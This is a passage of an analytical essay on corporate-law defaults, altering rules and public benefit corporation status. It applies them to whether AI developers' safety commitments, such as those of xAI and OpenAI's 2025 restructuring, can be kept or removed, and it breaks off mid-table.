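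Klausner and Marcel Kahan developed the second explanation. Each time a court interprets a standard term, every company that uses the term learns more about what it means. A company with its own clause has to pay for its own lawsuits and gets no help from other companies' cases. This could keep companies on a default even when many would prefer something else, and it explains plain vanilla charters well.

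It explains exculpation less well, because the duty of care had a long line of precedents and companies left it anyway. They could at least all move to the same statutory wording. Opportunity waivers are a harder case. Rauterberg and Talley found only one Delaware decision that discussed the waiver statute, compared with at least 269 cases that invoked the one on carelessness. Companies adopted waivers without knowing much about how courts would read them. (The old doctrine was itself unpredictable, so they may not have given up much certainty.)

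Hansmann notes that a public company can last for a century or more, but its charter is hard to update. If the company keeps a statutory default, the legislature and courts will update that rule for the company. Before 1963, for example, Delaware's default rule required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve a merger. The legislature then lowered the threshold to a majority. A company that had written the two-thirds rule into its own charter would have needed a two-thirds vote to remove it.

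On this view, unusual charters should be most common where updating is easy or unnecessary. Small firms with a few owners do tend to have them, since the owners can renegotiate, and so do start-ups that expect to reorganise within a few years. In 1994 United Airlines adopted an elaborate charter that gave its employees voting control, but designed the special terms to expire within twenty years.

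Hansmann doubts that drafting costs explain why fair price rules were so much more common in Georgia, since any company could have copied one from another company's charter at little cost. He thinks companies may prefer a term that the state will keep up to date. Häusermann's simpler explanation is that courts look closely at takeover defences, and a statute reassures a company that its fair price rule is legal. The difference they are trying to explain is also smaller after Listokin's adjustments.

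Relying on the state is also risky, since managers can lobby it. When courts in several states ruled that boards could not adopt poison pills on their own authority, legislators quickly changed the law to let boards do so.

The fourth explanation, from Bebchuk and Hamdani, is that managers can protect any default they favor because only the board can propose an amendment. This fits the contrast between fair price rules and directors' liability better than the other three do.

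However, 13 of the 23 opt-out states let companies opt out of the fair price rule through a bylaw, which shareholders can normally pass without the board. Hardly any companies did so. High voting thresholds may be part of the reason. In Maryland, holders of 80 percent of all outstanding shares must vote for a bylaw that opts out of the state's law on mergers after a takeover. If the holders of 15 percent don't vote, which is about normal, 94 percent of the rest must vote in favour. But *If you Give Shareholders Power, do they Use it?* (Listokin, 2010) compared states that gave shareholders more and less power to opt out of anti-takeover laws without the board, and found little difference in the results. Shareholder passivity seems to keep some defaults in place too.

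### The argument for reversible defaults

Bebchuk and Hamdani derive a rule for lawmakers from the managers' veto. Suppose a legislature facing a new problem must choose between a lenient default, which managers prefer, and a strict one that restricts them. The legislature wants to maximise shareholder value, but shareholders will eventually know better than legislators which rule is best for their company. Legislators think there is a 55 percent chance that the lenient rule is better. Living under the wrong rule would cost shareholders 100, and amending the charter would cost 10.

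Bebchuk and Hamdani compare what happens if each rule turns out to be wrong, whereas the usual advice is to choose the lenient rule because it is more likely to be right. If the lenient rule is wrong, managers will not propose replacing it, so shareholders lose 100. If the strict rule is wrong, managers and shareholders both want to replace it, so the only loss is the 10 that an amendment costs.

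- Expected cost of the lenient default: 0.45 × 100 = 45
- Expected cost of the strict default: 0.55 × 10 = 5.5

The legislature should therefore choose the strict rule even though it is probably the wrong one. More generally, let p be the probability that the strict rule is better, L the loss from living under the wrong rule and C the cost of an amendment. The strict default is the better choice when

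(1 − p) × C < p × L, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

With these numbers, the strict default is preferable if there is more than about a 9 percent chance that it is the better rule. This threshold falls as the stakes rise relative to the cost of an amendment.

Managers sometimes give way, though the calculation assumes they never do. After Pennsylvania passed an extreme anti-takeover law, pressure from institutional investors led most of the state's companies to opt out. But the conclusion holds even if managers can't always block a change. If shareholders had a 60 percent chance of forcing a change from the lenient rule, its expected cost would fall from 45 to 20.7, still nearly four times that of the strict rule.

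Bebchuk and Hamdani thought the choice of default mattered much less for companies that had not yet gone public. Founders could write a different term into the first charter, so a bad default would cost them only the drafting. That looks optimistic, since 97 percent of new companies in Listokin's opt-out states kept the fair price rule. Enriques, Gilson and Pacces, in *The Case for an Unbiased Takeover Law*, would give newly public companies strict defaults as well, written against the interests of managers and controlling shareholders.

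A lenient default does less harm if shareholders can replace it through a bylaw without the board's cooperation, and Bebchuk and Hamdani would accept one on that condition. They approve of Delaware's approach to directors' liability, which kept the strict rule as the default and let companies opt into the lenient one. They criticise the states that made anti-takeover protection the default and required a charter amendment to remove it.

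Another concern is that shareholders may have agreed to a term before anyone knew what it would come to mean. A staggered board was a fairly mild takeover defence until the late 1980s, when Delaware decisions let boards combine it with a poison pill to hold off a bidder for more than a year. Institutional investors then stopped supporting new staggered boards, and management proposals for them fell from 90 in 1988 to nine in 1998. But shareholders could not remove an existing one from a charter unless the directors proposed it.

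### A safety default would probably disappear

None of these studies covers AI developers, so this is an inference. Suppose a statute by default bars developers from releasing a new model until outside experts have tested it. Managers would lose time and discretion, and investors would lose revenue. Takeover defences lasted because managers wanted them. A safety default that both groups dislike would have no insider to defend it, so it is closer to directors' liability for carelessness, which over 90 percent of companies in Romano's sample removed.

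The case for reversible defaults doesn't apply to safety clauses, because it is based only on gains and losses to shareholders. In the earlier example, a safety clause costs shareholders $1 billion. If an amendment costs $10 million, managers will propose removing the clause and shareholders will approve, however much harm it prevents for everyone else. Bebchuk and Hamdani find strict defaults attractive because a company can easily discard them if managers and shareholders agree, but this is the main weakness of a default that protects outsiders.

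The history of exculpation also suggests that requiring fixed wording for an opt-out has a drawback, because it gives lawyers a reason to think copying the clause is safe.

### Where the analogy may fail

The analogy holds only if no insider wants the protection. Some founders do want it, and if they control the board they can refuse to propose its removal, just as other managers refuse to propose giving up takeover defences. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they could also vote down a removal. A safety term could then be very sticky, but only while those founders keep control and remain committed to it.

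Ownership also differs. Bebchuk and Hamdani wrote about public companies with many scattered shareholders, whereas a private AI developer may have a few large investors who can agree on an amendment among themselves. If, as Hansmann argues, such companies change their terms more readily, an unwanted safety default would disappear even faster.

A developer might also keep a costly term, or adopt one voluntarily, to attract researchers who care about safety or customers who worry about accidents. Losing those researchers or customers could cost far more than amending the charter. Klausner gives some support to the idea that such pressure can work without legal force. Many companies had independent boards and audit committees before the law required them, although none of the charters he read committed the companies to having them. He suggests that such arrangements can last because abandoning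 them would hurt the share price or the managers' reputations.

His evidence also shows the limits of that pressure. Companies adopted the practices but kept the freedom to drop them, so a developer that wants to impress recruits may choose a published policy over a charter term. Employees also often own shares, which gives them some of the investors' reasons to remove a protection once it becomes expensive. In Pennsylvania, outside pressure persuaded boards to give up a default they liked, but it came from institutional investors, who had votes and were protecting their own money.

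## How much depends on who must agree to a change?

Defaults that suit managers last partly because only the board can propose a charter amendment, so it can block changes. This power is part of an altering rule, which determines whose consent a change needs and whom the change binds. Two states with the same default can get very different results if one lets the board drop it alone and the other requires approval from holders of four-fifths of the shares.

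### The price of opting out

*Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) defines altering rules as the necessary and sufficient conditions for replacing a default with another legal result. Under American sales law, for example, a seller can avoid the implied warranty that goods are of ordinary quality by using the word "merchantability" in the disclaimer or by selling the goods "with all faults", but a vaguer disclaimer may fail.

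An altering rule should usually be easy to follow, since lawmakers who choose a default don't mind if people change it. Ayres saw two reasons for making some altering rules harder to follow. People may opt out by mistake, which is why American buyers get three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman, though few do. Opting out may also hurt somebody, but not badly enough to justify a ban. Lawmakers can then deliberately make opting out difficult, so that only people with a lot to gain will do it.

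In Ayres's numerical example, 100 pairs of contracting parties would all like to replace a default. The new term is worth $5 to each of 80 pairs and $100 to each of the other 20. Each pair that adopts it causes $25 of harm to other people.

| Cost of opting out | Who opts out | Net gain, counting the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 100 pairs | −$100 |
| $5.01 | The 20 pairs with most to gain | $1,399.80 |
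| $100.01 | Nobody | $0 |

With the middle price of $5.01, the 20 pairs gain $2,000, do $500 of harm and spend about $100 on opting out. This beats both a free choice and a rule that is mandatory in practice. But the example assumes that every opt-out does the same harm. If the 20 pairs with the most to gain did $150 of harm each, the price would stop the wrong pairs from opting out.

Restrictions on changing a default also have to cover every way of avoiding it. *Altering Rules, Cumulative Voting, and Venture Capital* describes how California's legislature protected cumulative voting, which helps minority shareholders elect a director. Legislators blocked several ways of avoiding the rule and made it very hard to opt out of, though not quite mandatory. But they left two loopholes that made many of the restrictions irrelevant.

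### Who decides for whom

McDonnell had already applied the idea to companies in *Sticky Defaults and Altering Rules in Corporate Law* (2007). According to Rauterberg and Sanga's *Altering Rules* (2025), McDonnell compared altering rules by how hard they make a change, and argued that sticky defaults could deal with shareholders' inattention without a mandatory rule. Rauterberg and Sanga think difficulty is only one consideration. They also ask whose consent a change needs, which they call process, and whom it binds, which they call scope.

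| Instrument | Who must agree | Whom it binds | What the bargaining is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | The board, then a majority of shares | Usually everyone in the company | One offer, take it or leave it |
| Board resolution | The board | Usually everyone in the company | None, because the board decides |
| Shareholder agreement | Everyone who signs | Those who sign | Offers and counter-offers |

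The right-hand column matters because a change in the rules usually also divides the gains. Suppose a proposal would create $100 million of value and set how managers and shareholders split it. If the change requires a charter amendment, the board makes shareholders one offer. Even if they would get only $1 million, they do better by accepting than by refusing, so in theory the board can keep almost everything. In practice it will probably offer more, because people reject offers that seem insulting and the board will need shareholders' votes again. If the change requires only a board resolution, shareholders can't refuse it and can only remove the directors afterwards.

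A shareholder agreement allows real negotiation, and the side that can afford to wait gets more. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard model, two sides take turns making offers and each delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. If δ₁ is the fraction of the value that survives one delay for the side that makes the first offer, and δ₂ is the fraction for the other side, the first side's share is

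(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

If a delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent for each side, the side that makes the first offer gets about 53 percent. If that side loses only 5 percent while the other still loses 10, its share rises to about 69 percent. An AI developer that needs money for its next training run is likely to be the less patient side, so an investor who wants a safety term removed can gain a lot by waiting.

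Rauterberg and Sanga like shareholder agreements because everyone who signs presumably expects to gain, and because people who can make counter-offers have more reason to invent useful terms. Their favourite example is a 2023 Delaware Court of Chancery decision about Fugue, a cloud-security company that was struggling to raise money. An investor named George Rich agreed to lead a rescue if the other shareholders promised not to sue him over a later sale of the company. They sued anyway after the sale, arguing that nobody can waive the duty of loyalty.

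The court held that such a promise can be valid if it covers a specific transaction and is reasonable. Reasonableness depends partly on how clear the promise was and whether the people who made it were sophisticated and had lawyers. Only those who sign lose the right to sue, so in a listed company with thousands of shareholders the duty of loyalty remains mandatory in practice.

Rauterberg and Sanga conclude from cases like this that anyone who wants to prohibit a change outright should have to show that every plausible altering rule would fail. They stop short of saying that every rule should be a default, and they would not let a charter waive the duty of loyalty for all shareholders at once. Still, this burden may be impossible to meet, since by their own account the possible combinations of process and scope are endless, while a legislature has to choose among the few designs that somebody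 has tried.

### The Moelis agreement

A contract that formally binds only its signatories can still change the company for everyone else. Before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, it signed an agreement that gave its founder, Ken Moelis, a veto over nearly every significant decision. The agreement also required the board to recommend his candidates to shareholders in director elections and put them on important committees.

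A pension fund challenged the agreement, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down several of its main terms. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute, the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise. Sanga and Rauterberg stress in *Rethinking Shareholder Contracting* that the court objected to how power was moved away from the board, not to moving it in principle. Moelis had negotiated privately with a board he effectively controlled, whereas a charter amendment would have gone to a vote of all the shareholders.

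Within weeks, the committee of Delaware lawyers that drafts changes to the corporate statute proposed reversing the decision. The legislature reversed it the same year by adding section 122(18). A board can now sign its powers over to a shareholder by contract without the other shareholders' agreement, provided the charter could have contained the same term.

Defenders of the new section answer that directors still owe their usual duties, so shareholders can sue over an abusive contract. Rauterberg and Sanga think this protection is mostly an illusion. In Delaware, shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must have owned stock when the alleged wrong occurred. People who buy shares when a company goes public therefore can't challenge a contract it signed the month before, and the shareholders who can are often the founder's allies or funds about to sell.

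They would let companies make such contracts but require the consent of shareholders who are not parties to them. A majority or a third of those shareholders might have to approve, or the contract could take effect unless enough of them objected within a set period.

One good argument for using a contract is that a company can break it. An act that violates the charter is void, but one that violates a contract may be valid and leave the company owing damages or facing some other remedy, so a later board can escape a bad term by paying. This is a drawback for a safety commitment. If a contract gives someone a veto over the release of dangerous models, a board might decide that a release is worth the damages.

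Section 122(18) could also help a mission guardian. Without investor approval, a board could sell a single share to a safety trust and give the trust a veto over model releases. But the board could just as easily give the company's largest investor a veto over safety spending. It could also cancel the trust's veto later without asking shareholders, if the trustees agreed.

Outsiders may not notice any of this. Fisch's *Stealth Governance* (2022) describes shareholder agreements as a less visible way for start-ups to rewrite the usual rules than the unequal voting shares that Google made familiar in 2004. In 2021, Delaware's Supreme Court decided that shareholders could waive by contract their right to have a court value their shares in a merger. Fisch would allow that waiver only in the charter, where anyone can read it.

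### Frozen charters

High voting thresholds can block changes that almost everyone wants. In *Frozen Charters*, Hirst studied what happened after the New York Stock Exchange changed its broker voting rules in 2012.

Many investors hold their shares through a broker and never say how they want to vote. On average, these uninstructed shares make up about 10 percent of a company's shares. The exchange had gradually limited when brokers could vote them, because a broker has no financial stake in the result. In 2012 it stopped brokers from voting them on charter and bylaw amendments. The shares then went unvoted, which has the same effect as a vote against a charter amendment.

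The board of the oil company Phillips 66 proposed a charter amendment that failed even though more than 98 percent of the votes cast were in favour. Changing that part of the charter required the approval of 80 percent of outstanding shares, and the owners of 16 percent gave no voting instructions. That left 84 percent that could be voted, so if the owners of another 4 percent had stayed away, the amendment would have needed all the remaining votes.

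In the three years after the change, 63 amendments failed even though at least 90 percent of the votes cast supported them. Hirst calculates that 54 would have passed under the old rule, assuming that other shareholders would have voted the same way. Between 13 and 15 percent of American public companies could no longer amend some part of their charter. The danger that the exchange wanted to prevent, brokers pushing through a change that most shareholders oppose, would have arisen at about 0.1 percent of companies. (Hirst had helped to run a project whose clients pressed Phillips 66 and other companies for such amendments, but the result rests on vote counts.)

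The charters became harder to amend because the exchange changed its policy on who could vote, even though no legislature had acted and no company had changed its voting threshold. The same threshold can therefore be much harder to meet at one company than at another. Suppose an AI developer writes an 80 percent requirement into its safety clause while it has ten investors. All ten will vote, and they could remove the clause in a week. If the developer later goes public and its shares are widely held, the clause may become almost impossible to remove. It may also become almost impossible to strengthen, which is a problem because AI's risks change every year.

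### Delaware lowers the vote for PBCs

Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013 with unusually strict altering rules, then relaxed them twice. The figures below are fractions of the outstanding stock.

| Year of the rule | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90 percent | Two-thirds |
| 2015 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| 2020 | A majority | A majority |

Founders who set up a new company as a PBC never needed a vote, so the 90 percent rule affected only existing companies that wanted to convert. Delaware had good reason to drop the rule, because if 10 percent of a listed company's shares are uninstructed, as in Hirst's average, reaching 90 percent requires every other share to be voted in favour.

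The change to the second column matters more for safety commitments. Before 2020, shareholders with a little over a third of the stock could keep a company a PBC, but now they need half. Suppose a developer's founders and employees hold 40 percent of the votes and want to keep its public purpose, while investors hold 60 percent and want to drop it. The founders and employees could have blocked the change under the old rule, but they lose under the new one unless they also control the board and refuse to propose the amendment.

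The two-thirds rule had also applied to mergers that would leave shareholders with stock in an ordinary company, which closed the kind of loophole that California left open. Legislators made both protections optional in 2020, so a PBC that wants either one must now write it into its charter.

Making exit easier may attract more companies, because a board will more readily try a status it can later abandon. If 100 companies convert and 40 leave, 60 PBCs remain, which is more than if ten convert and all stay. This argument is reasonable for companies in general but less reassuring for advanced AI, where only a handful of developers are important and losing one could matter a great deal.

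### What PBC status requires

The statute does not say how much weight a PBC's directors must give to each of the interests they balance. Suppose a board must decide whether to delay a model for three months of extra testing, at a cost of $400 million in sales. In an ordinary company, shareholders might complain that the board was giving their money away, although courts would usually defer to the board. A PBC's board can defend the delay as part of its duty, but it can defend an immediate release in the same way, because the statute's test for a balanced decision is so easy to pass. PBC status therefore gives directors more room to act on safety concerns but puts little pressure on them to do so.

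A PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company did. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use a third party's standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

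Only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the balancing duty. At a $500 billion developer, going public lowers the required stake from $10 billion of stock to $2 million. Many more people could then sue, but they must still be shareholders, and winning may reduce the profits of the company they own stock in.

The public cannot sue, even when it is the stated beneficiary. If a developer's stated purpose is to protect humanity from dangerous AI, a victim of its model can't sue the directors for failing to balance the victim's interests against profit. The victim might still have an ordinary claim for injury, but that would be equally true if the company were not a PBC. (At OpenAI, state attorneys general also have some power, because a charity controls the company.)

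Directors face little financial risk even from shareholder lawsuits. Delaware used to let a PBC state in its charter that failing to balance interests would not count as disloyalty or bad faith when a court decided on damages, provided the director had no conflict of interest. In 2020 legislators made this the default, so a company that wants stricter liability must now say so in its charter. Most charters already free directors from damages for carelessness. Together the two terms leave a director who has no conflict of interest with almost no risk of paying damages, although a court could still order the company to do something or stop doing it.

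### The charters of listed PBCs

A PBC can fix many of these weaknesses by writing stronger terms into its charter. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, checked whether companies do. The study compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been publicly traded, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions, with 340 charters from ordinary companies. The ordinary companies were of similar size, were incorporated in the same states, and had been listed for as long.

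Dammann looked at how hard each charter was to amend, whether some shares carried extra votes, how far the charter limited shareholder lawsuits and how well it shielded the board from shareholder pressure. Some PBCs had several terms that reinforced their public commitment, some had none, and most were in between. Signals outside the charter, such as certification by the nonprofit B Lab, also varied.

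Terms that make it hard for shareholders to replace a board let it put the company's mission ahead of profit, but they also protect the directors' jobs, so it can be hard to tell which purpose they serve. Managers of ordinary companies have wanted such protection for decades without any mission to defend. A longer list of these terms is therefore only weak evidence of a stronger commitment to the mission. A higher vote threshold for abandoning the public benefit would be better evidence, because it protects the mission directly and does little for the directors.

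PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to adopt the reinforcing terms. Dammann concludes that weak charters may reflect lawyers' inexperience, and that legislators should wait before tightening the rules. That may be right, since nineteen companies have given lawyers little practice. But companies that care more about their mission may also look for lawyers who know the field, in which case more experience among lawyers would not lead other companies to adopt the terms. And the rapid spread of exculpation clauses in the 1980s suggests that lawyers learn quickly when their clients want a term.

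### How xAI dropped its status

Elon Musk's xAI shows how little an exit may require. The company filed its articles of incorporation, the equivalent of a Delaware charter, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. Several months later, Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that xAI had chosen Nevada's version of PBC status, and compared the company with OpenAI and Anthropic.

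On paper, Nevada required more disclosure than Delaware does. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI would need a yearly outside assessment of its social impact and would have to publish a report. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, about fourteen months after incorporating. MediaPost noted that Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI at the time.

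A Nevada company gives up benefit corporation status by amending its articles, so xAI needed the consent of its board and its shareholders. In a young private company, that can mean a founder and a few investment funds. The people the status was supposed to benefit had no vote. Delaware would have offered no more protection, because by 2024 a majority of the shares was enough there.

The change was in the state's records from the start, but hardly anyone seems to have checked them before CNBC did. In May 2025, a year after the change, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI with Anthropic among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs.

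Rauterberg and Sanga treat notice and disclosure as less fundamental features of an altering rule than who consents and whom the change binds. That makes sense for shareholders, who have to hear about an amendment to vote on it. People without a vote, such as employees and customers, can only object or leave, and they can't do either until they know about the amendment. If Nevada had required xAI to announce its amendment a month before the vote, the company would have lost almost nothing, and its employees and customers could have responded before the decision was made.

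## What became of the safety protections in OpenAI's structure?

xAI dropped its public commitment with the consent of its own board and shareholders. When OpenAI tried to loosen its commitments in 2024, a charity controlled the company, so it also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That took about a year. OpenAI ended up keeping some protections that it had planned to drop, but it narrowed others and got rid of the cap on its investors' profits.

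### A charity that set out to build AGI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several researchers founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. They worried that Google, which owned the leading AI lab DeepMind, would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would answer to its shareholders for how it used the technology.

The nonprofit's charter, as amended in a 2020 filing, gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rules out "the private gain of any person" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, 2025). Building AGI is one way to serve that purpose, but if someone else could build it more safely, the purpose might require OpenAI to step aside.

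The 2018 OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met this description, so it could easily avoid the promise without deleting it. The promise was still on the company's website in September 2026.

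### The profit cap

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, but by 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions for computing power. They set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the 2018 OpenAI Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also reserved any AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

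The subsidiary capped what each investor could earn. Let I be the amount invested, m the cap multiple, and R what the stake would have paid without a cap. Then

Investor's payout = the smaller of R and m × I

Nonprofit's payout = R − m × I, or zero if that is negative

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. If it would have paid $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

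Until these investors had made 100 times their money, they had the usual reasons to want fast growth. After that, they gained nothing from further profit, so they had no financial reason to accept more risk. The cap was therefore a weak restraint on everyday commercial pressure. It mattered mostly if AI became as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, because most of the money would then go to the charity.

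### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. The directors explained only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

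The board had the same legal power before and after that week. But OpenAI was worth little without its staff, so in practice the directors needed the employees' consent, even though the charter gave employees no vote.

This is limited evidence about safety, because the directors never said that they were stopping a dangerous project, and employees might have reacted differently if they had. The dismissal alarmed investors, who reportedly objected to the nonprofit's control afterwards. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the company planned to end that control to reassure them. A body responsible for protecting a company's mission may therefore be worse off if it uses its power and fails than if it never tries.

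### The plan to end nonprofit control

In recent funding rounds, some investors had also negotiated the right to withhold promised money, or to get their investment back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the new company and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that its rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, and that its own structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

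The *Not For Private Gain* letter of April 2025 asked Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California to stop the plan. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Lucian Bebchuk, who, with Hamdani, had argued for reversible defaults.

They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. A charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, and the nonprofit's purpose was to make AGI go well. Controlling a leading AI developer served that purpose directly, and the nonprofit could not have bought similar influence elsewhere with the proceeds. The letter compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

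On OpenAI's need for capital, the signatories pointed out that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever this helped the mission. Ending nonprofit control would therefore make a difference only when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. They added that investors' stated complaint was about the unfamiliar profit caps, and that OpenAI had not explained why addressing that complaint required ending nonprofit control.

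Later events support this last point. Investors evidently did not need the nonprofit to give up everything, since OpenAI dropped the caps but kept a form of nonprofit control, and within a year the nonprofit's stake had risen from about $130 billion to nearly $200 billion.

On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain (2025) called the new proposal a possible "step in the right direction" but asked for more detail. OpenAI was still defending its plans ten days after the announcement. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused a separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions".

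It is hard to know how much the letter mattered. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, six months before the letter appeared. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the final terms, also credits several changes to talks with them. Jennings and Bonta could go to court, which gave them leverage beyond the signatories' public argument.

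### Why charity law gave the states a say

In an ordinary company, the board and the holders of a majority of the shares could have approved a change like this, and the public would have had no say. The attorneys general could intervene only because OpenAI's controlling owner was a charity.

Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as Jennings's office put it. Bonta's authority came from a California statute that makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. These laws gave people without a vote a representative who could sue, which corporate law does not give them.

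Charity law also holds directors to a stricter duty. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets is not binding, even if directors with no personal interest approved it. The business judgment rule would usually protect directors of an ordinary company who made the same decision.

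This protection is limited by what the charity owns. The December 2024 plan would have left the attorneys general supervising a grant-maker with a block of shares. The attorney general who represents humanity's interests is also an elected official who answers to voters in one state. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) begins with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue. In it, OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in California and to give notice before moving them, which may benefit California but does not make AI safer.

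### The 2025 terms

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit subsidiary became a PBC named OpenAI Group.

| Protection | Before October 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's purpose | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Kept, and OpenAI Group has the same mission |
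| The 2018 OpenAI Charter | Came first, under agreements that investors and employees signed | Weakened: OpenAI Group must publish it, but its own charter does not include it |
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | Weakened: only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Control over management of the business | Weakened: the nonprofit appoints all directors, but shareholders can also remove them |
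| Independent majority on the board | Promised | Kept, but OpenAI Group's board judges who is independent |
| Safety committee's power to stop a release | In place | Kept, and now part of the terms with both states |
| Profit cap | Profits above the cap went to the nonprofit | Removed; the nonprofit has a 26 percent stake and a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Removed |
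| State oversight | General powers over charities | Added: regular meetings, a yearly public report and notice of major changes |

### Safety and security decisions

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance profit against other interests, as the directors of any PBC do. But on safety and security they may consider only the mission, and the company's charter forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of delaying a model for extra testing, they would have to ignore the $400 million in lost sales.

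This is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, but directors who wanted to release the model could still argue that an early release served humanity. They might say that patients need the medical advances it would bring, or that a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret that the duty does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

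The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The committee's right to approve safety decisions comes from a contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group, and a board resolution of September 2024 defines the committee's authority. Neither document is public. A veto in a contract can be easier to break than one in a charter. If OpenAI Group broke this contract, the nonprofit would be the party with the right to sue, and most of its directors are also directors of OpenAI Group.

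### Control by overlapping boards

The nonprofit holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

For now, shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares when the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. If each share carries one vote, shareholders would need about 90 percent of the shares outside the nonprofit, so Microsoft could block the removal too. Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. Removal will become easier if new share sales dilute the nonprofit's stake.

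The overlap between the boards is a more immediate weakness. When the deal closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, with Kolter the only exception. If those seven approve a risky plan as directors of OpenAI Group, they are unlikely to dismiss themselves for it as directors of the nonprofit. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Both attorneys general required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board, and California required yearly training for directors who sit on both.

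### The price of the profit cap

The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. It reportedly held about 2 percent of the equity before the deal. Its new 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion.

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a fair exchange. Suppose the caps for all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $16 billion under the old terms, compared with $208 billion now. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion now. On these numbers, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse above that.

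The nonprofit therefore gained if OpenAI is merely very successful, but lost in the extreme outcome for which its founders designed the cap. It recovers part of that loss through a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. *Not For Private Gain* raised the concern that this would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed over caution, including when its safety committee reviews a model. The 26 percent stake creates the same incentive on a larger scale.

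### Who can undo the 2025 terms

The safety terms last only as long as the people who can change them want to keep them. California's rights under its agreement with OpenAI depend on what OpenAI wants to change.

| What would change | Whose consent OpenAI needs | The state's part |
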